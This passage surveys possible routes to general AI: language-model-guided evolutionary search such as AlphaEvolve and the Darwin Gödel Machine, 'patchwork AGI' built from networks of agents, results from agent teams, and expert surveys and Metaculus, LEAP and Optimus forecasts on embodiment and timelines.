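On Earth, new organisms create new problems and opportunities for others. Trees gave animals somewhere to climb, and climbing animals became prey for others. Tierra's parasites did this on a small scale, but there were few other ways to survive in the simulated computer. In 2020 Wang and colleagues gave POET a way to generate much more varied terrain, and it kept producing new challenges after the original version had stopped, though the walkers still only learned to walk.

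To produce intelligence, a simulation would have to keep creating problems that reward better thinking, and nobody knows how to ensure this. Endless novelty wouldn't be enough, since bacteria have kept evolving for billions of years without becoming intelligent.

### Letting a language model suggest the mutations

Clune proposed in 2019 that researchers should try to build an "AI-generating algorithm", a process that starts simple and produces general AI largely by itself. It would search for good network designs and learning methods, and generate the environments to test them in. His main argument was that learned methods had replaced hand-designed ones in field after field, and he expected the same to happen to the design of AI. He thought this might be the fastest path to general AI, though it could need an enormous amount of computation.

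Language models have made such searches much more efficient. A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, but a language model can suggest changes that a good programmer might try. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, has Gemini propose changes to a program, tests the results, and uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a long-used method from 1969.

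Clune has worked on two similar systems. In OMNI-EPIC (2024), a language model writes the code for new environments and a model also judges whether they are interesting, so the tasks are not limited to a short list of obstacles. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a programming agent rewrites its own code. The system also keeps many weaker versions, because one may later lead to something better. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Only the agent's tools and procedures evolved, while its language model stayed the same.

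These systems are more promising than Tierra but less like natural evolution. If one of them produced strong AI, nobody would have designed the final result, yet the search would have relied at every step on a model trained on human writing. Without the model, the search could only make random changes, so most of the credit would belong to the laboratory route.

### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group of agents writes a financial report that no single member has all the skills to write. One agent takes the job and passes parts of it to others: one searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. The first agent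 then combines the results.

Economic incentives could make a network of AI agents grow without anyone planning it. The best models are expensive, so for most jobs a business will choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates a market for specialized agents, which can buy skills from each other. The agents need a common way to communicate, and companies have already introduced standards for this, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if it becomes nearly free, the network could grow very fast, or improve suddenly when someone adds a better program for assigning work.

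The network wouldn't need a body, because it could hire people for physical jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. They compare the network to a company, which can do things that no employee could do alone. The comparison supports the idea less than it seems to, because every company so far has consisted of people who already had general intelligence.

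### What agent teams can do

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude had written a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and could compile the Linux operating system. The copies worked well in parallel while there were many separate bugs to fix. But when they started on Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, and Carlini had to find a way to split up the work.

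By September, models could do more of the organizing. The newsletter Latent.Space, which had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model could direct and evaluate other agents, including some running on different models.

Teams of agents don't always do better than a single agent. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues compared the two, giving them the same tools and computing budget. A team with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Much of the thinking that agents still do badly, such as choosing a research direction, seems closer to these planning tasks.

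Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. But having many agents doesn't by itself produce a division of labour. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had 1.5 million registered accounts, though the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind them. The agents mostly posted and commented, and nobody has shown that together they could solve problems that one good agent couldn't.

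### Where would the intelligence come from?

The main objection to the network hypothesis is that the agents run on a small number of laboratory-trained models. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in this, since copies of one model may coordinate more easily and have fewer conflicting aims. But copies also share weaknesses. Different tools and instructions can make them specialists, as in the financial example, but if the underlying model has poor judgment about which problems matter, its copies probably will too.

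Better models also weaken the case for expecting a network to reach general intelligence before a single model does. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Less than a year later, single models could finish some that take a week. According to *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026), OpenAI said that Astra, one model from one laboratory, probably marked the beginning of AGI. If that is right, a single model got there before a patchwork of agents did, although the distinction is less clear when a model directs a team of other agents.

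The parts of a patchwork AGI would have learned from human data and digital tasks, so in most cases it would not really be a fourth route to strong AI. The main difference would be where strong AI's abilities would first appear. That would matter for safety, because a company can test a model before releasing it, but nobody is responsible for testing a network that belongs to thousands of owners.

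Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. A fair test should give the best single agent as much time, money and access to tools as the whole group. Otherwise, the group might look more intelligent than its members only because it had more resources.

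## What have experts and forecasters predicted?

Researchers have often surveyed experts about when strong AI will arrive, but only a few surveys have covered what kind of system it will be or who will build it. In those few, most respondents did not think robots were essential, although many thought some kind of body would help. Forecasters now expect a company to build the first strong AI. Their dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are predicting different kinds of machines.

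### Will it need a body?

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people who attended AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general AI. One of the three, Ben Goertzel, developed the virtual pets. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they asked whether the first AGIs would have physical, virtual or minimal bodies. An earlier magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), reports that a few of the 21 were "highly bullish on robotics" as the path to AGI, while the rest thought robotics probably wasn't necessary.

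That is a clear majority, but the group was very small, and most of its members worked on AI software. Someone who thinks robots are unnecessary may still expect a virtual body to matter, as Goertzel did.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked a larger group which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. They received 170 responses in 2012 and 2013 from four groups, including the most-cited AI researchers. People could choose as many approaches as they liked. These are some of the results:

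| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

About a third of respondents chose embodied systems, but only about seven people chose robotics. Perhaps many thought that sensing and acting mattered but that a virtual body would be enough, or they saw robotics as a use for AI rather than a way to create it. Simulated worlds were not on the list, so we can't tell which explanation is right. People who chose embodied systems did not expect human-level machines later than other respondents did.

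In hindsight, the respondents underrated the combination that produced language models. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets each got less than 40%, while cognitive science, which has contributed less so far, came first. About a third chose "other methods currently completely unknown", which suggests that many didn't think the right approach existed yet.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked about embodiment more recently. Its survey had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics, according to The Decoder. Only 31% of respondents, or about 147 people, answered the questions about embodied AI. Of these, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. When asked whether research on embodied AI requires robots or can use simulated worlds, 52% said robots were useful and 20% said they were essential. Thirty-five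 percent considered artificial evolution a promising route to embodied AI.

Three-quarters of the group considered the subject relevant to their own research, but only one in five thought that robots were indispensable. Nobody asked them whether strong AI needs a body, and a body can be important for research without being necessary for strong AI. According to the report's chapter on embodiment, an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video, but embodiment is "not strictly necessary" for learning about causes.

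In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging the methods of early 2025, which laboratories have since extended with much more reinforcement learning. Their doubts about those methods don't necessarily mean they thought robots were a better route.

### Who will build it?

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a conference on machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked participants for the probability that each kind of organisation would be the first to develop a human-level machine. The 35 respondents rated industry, academia and the military highest. The differences between these three were not statistically significant, though with so few responses only a large difference would have been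 significant. Small groups and open-source projects generally got lower probabilities.

Some people wrote in their own answers, including the finance industry, "environmental bacterial" (the meaning is unclear), and a project to build a narrow AI that produces a general one by accident. The last idea was reasonable. Researchers trained the early language models to predict text, and nobody wrote the rules that let them translate or program. But companies then spent heavily on enlarging these models in the hope of reaching AGI, so strong AI from a language model would now hardly be an accident.

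Opinion has since moved towards industry. On the forecasting website Metaculus, users give an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a for-profit company and 11% that it will be part of a government project. This doesn't make any of the three routes more likely than the others, because companies are pursuing all of them.

### Would more money help?

Baum and colleagues also asked how much sooner AGI would arrive if governments or investors spent $100 billion a year on research. Most participants thought the money would make little difference, and their dates moved by only a few years. AI Impacts notes that some of the forms mistakenly listed $1 billion, so not everyone answered the same question.

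The participants gave several reasons for doubting that more money would help. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some feared that researchers would become fundraisers and administrators, or that a well-funded field would suppress dissent. Others pointed to the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded effort in the 1980s based on a single approach. As Goertzel and colleagues observe, these people would have benefited from the money, so their doubts were probably sincere.

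Even so, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by late summer, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). Not all of this revenue goes to research, but it helps pay for the enormous training runs that have brought much of the progress since 2020. The participants seem to have underestimated how much an approach that already worked could improve with more money.

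They were partly right about ideas. Eight researchers at Google came up with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, in 2017, and they needed far less than $100 billion to do it. Finding out what the design could do took far more computing power. The fear that money would concentrate on one approach also came true, and some people, such as Yann LeCun, think the field is neglecting better ones. There is no way to test whether spreading the money more widely would have worked better.

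### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and comparing them might suggest how much longer a machine would take if it also had to do something physical. The easier question is about a "weakly general" system, whose tests include a typed Turing test, part of a university entrance exam and an old video game.

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a stricter standard. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send it pictures and sound and try to expose it as a machine, according to a copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market. It must also do well in exams on many subjects, solve programming problems and, when connected to suitable robot hardware, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

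The AI has to be a single system, so a chatbot and an unrelated factory robot would not count together. It should be able to report its progress and identify objects while it builds the model, according to a clause that the software designer Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes.

These are the median forecasts, meaning the dates by which users think there is a 50% chance that each system will exist:

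| Question | October 2025 | Second half of 2026 | Middle half of the later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI, including the model car | October 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The gap shrank from about six years to just over three in roughly a year, almost entirely because the predicted date for the stricter definition moved earlier. This fits the rapid progress in robots and in general models that can control them, but the users may instead have become more optimistic about the other requirements.

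The stricter question is harder in several ways besides requiring a body, and its date depends on whichever requirement takes longest, so the three-year difference doesn't show how much time the body adds. For example, if software couldn't pass the long Turing test until 2029, the model car requirement would add less than two years.

The gap could also be too small. Some conditions of the easier question are hard to meet for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For instance, the system must have seen no more than a few copies of the entrance exam during training, which is difficult to ensure when a model learns from the whole web. A capable system might therefore exist well before anyone shows that it meets the conditions, in which case the wait between that system and the robot would be longer than three years.

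The forecasts suggest that Metaculus users don't expect physical tasks to delay general AI by decades. They don't cover how a system will learn. A laboratory could train a model on recordings, connect it to robot arms and have it build the car, much as researchers connected GPT-6 Astra to simulated arms.

### Later dates without a body

A forecast can be late even when the definition leaves out physical work entirely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. For the survey of April and May 2026, the panel's organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

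- It outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

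LEAP's experts expect an AI that only has to do mental work about 20 years later than Metaculus users expect one that can also build a model car. Most of that difference must come from the standard for mental work and the choice of forecasters. LEAP's standard of outperforming nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and teachers at almost all their mental work is much harder to meet than Metaculus's standard of passing a set of exams.

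Other forecasters have chosen narrower targets than strong AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios, predicts when AI will be able to replace the human programmers at an AI company. A system could do that job without being able to replace a teacher. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

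The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. As Lee points out, it didn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether the prediction came true. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and of the ten from 2025, he marked two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

### Software came early

Experts have mostly been too cautious about software. The median participant at AGI-09 gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2040 and produce work worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In 2025, GPT-4.5 convinced most of its judges that it was human, but in five-minute conversations. Baum and colleagues had told any participant who asked to think of an hour-long test, because a chatbot might pass a short one with tricks. The Riemann proof of November 2026 is a clearer case. A mathematician guided the work,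 and mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the result is surely of that standard.

People outside that conference were even more cautious. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting of prominent AI researchers, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% said it would never happen.

Forecasts made much closer to the event also turned out too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the views of 339 experts on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one by 2040. In 2026 AI helped to solve two, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. This doesn't prove the 60% wrong, but it happened within about a year, and the experts had given a 40% chance that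 it wouldn't happen in the next 15 years.

LEAP also asked its experts about METR's tests. In spring 2026, they expected the best public model to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year, and models to reach eight hours in 2030. According to Naam's and Faisal's figures, an OpenAI model reached almost nine hours before the end of 2026.

Some forecasts about software were too early. The Decoder reported that Metaculus users once gave January 2026 as the median date for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than their early 2020 estimate. That month has passed and the question is still open. Benaich expected AI agents to account for more than 5% of online sales at a large retailer, which didn't happen either.

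Sandberg and Bostrom once asked people which milestones would mean that human-level AI was at most five years away. One person's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If the Riemann proof counts, that answer implies human-level AI by November 2031.

### A birthday and a robot army

Goertzel has given dates for AGI since at least 2006, when he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". By "singularity" he meant roughly the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. In 2009, The New Atlantis reported from a conference that he said he had only seven years left, until 2016, although the original ten had assumed that people would really try.

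The World Economic Forum (2018) published experts' guesses about when human-level AI would arrive. Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, joking that he would delay it until then to have a great party. Kenneth Stanley, one of the developers of POET, guessed "between 20 and 2,000 years".

Goertzel later told an audience that AGI could arrive in three to eight years, according to Futurism. In January 2026, he wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026) that "we're not there yet". On 5 December, three days before the birthday jokingly predicted as the date for AGI, opinions still differed. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman had already declared that AGI was here, while LEAP's experts expected to wait another 24 years.

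Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, have been less accurate. 尝鲜派 (2026) recounts in *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* that in January 2025 Musk predicted 10,000 of them that year. A year later, he admitted that none was doing useful work in a factory. The third version is about eight months behind schedule.

Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started producing Optimus robots at its factory in Fremont, California, but did not disclose how many it had made. Musk said that a rate of 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, was at least another year away (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). He also postponed customer deliveries until late 2027 because of problems with the robots' hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). In December he repeated that Tesla would build useful robots at scale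 around the end of 2027, but again gave no number (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

These manufacturing forecasts matter for the robot route because robots can't learn from experience until someone has built them. Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise tasks repeatedly. If 20,000 robots each worked 16 hours a day, they would gather about 36 years of experience daily, far more than any existing project.

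These forecasts are not enough to show that software tends to arrive earlier than predicted and robots later. The software forecasts came mostly from surveys, while the Optimus forecasts came from Elon Musk, who has a commercial interest in the robots. Some progress in robotics has also been unexpectedly fast, such as the sudden ability of general models to control robots. A fairer test would ask the same independent panel about both and check the answers a few years later.

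### How a forecast splits by definition

A forecast of, say, a 76% chance that the laboratory route will lead to strong AI first may reflect quite different opinions, depending on how the forecaster defines strong AI. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, for example, uses a definition that requires acting on the physical world through a body, while LEAP's definition excludes physical tasks.

Here is how a forecaster might arrive at 76%, with made-up probabilities:

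1. There is a 70% chance that people will settle on a definition that excludes physical tasks. In that case, the laboratory route comes first 95% of the time.
2. There is a 30% chance that the definition will include physical tasks. In that case, the laboratory route comes first only 30% of the time.
3. The overall chance is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each definition is:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.665 + 0.09 = 0.755, or about 76%

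The 30% in the second step is above zero because a model that learned from recordings might still be the first that can do physical work.

If the forecaster decides that the two definitions are equally likely, the total falls to about 63%, even though the technology hasn't changed. Two people who agree about the technology could still give 95% and 30% because only the second requires the machine to make coffee. Forecasters who publish the separate numbers avoid this confusion, since readers can use the one that fits their own definition. For strong AI that only has to match people at cognitive tasks, the relevant number in this example is 95%.
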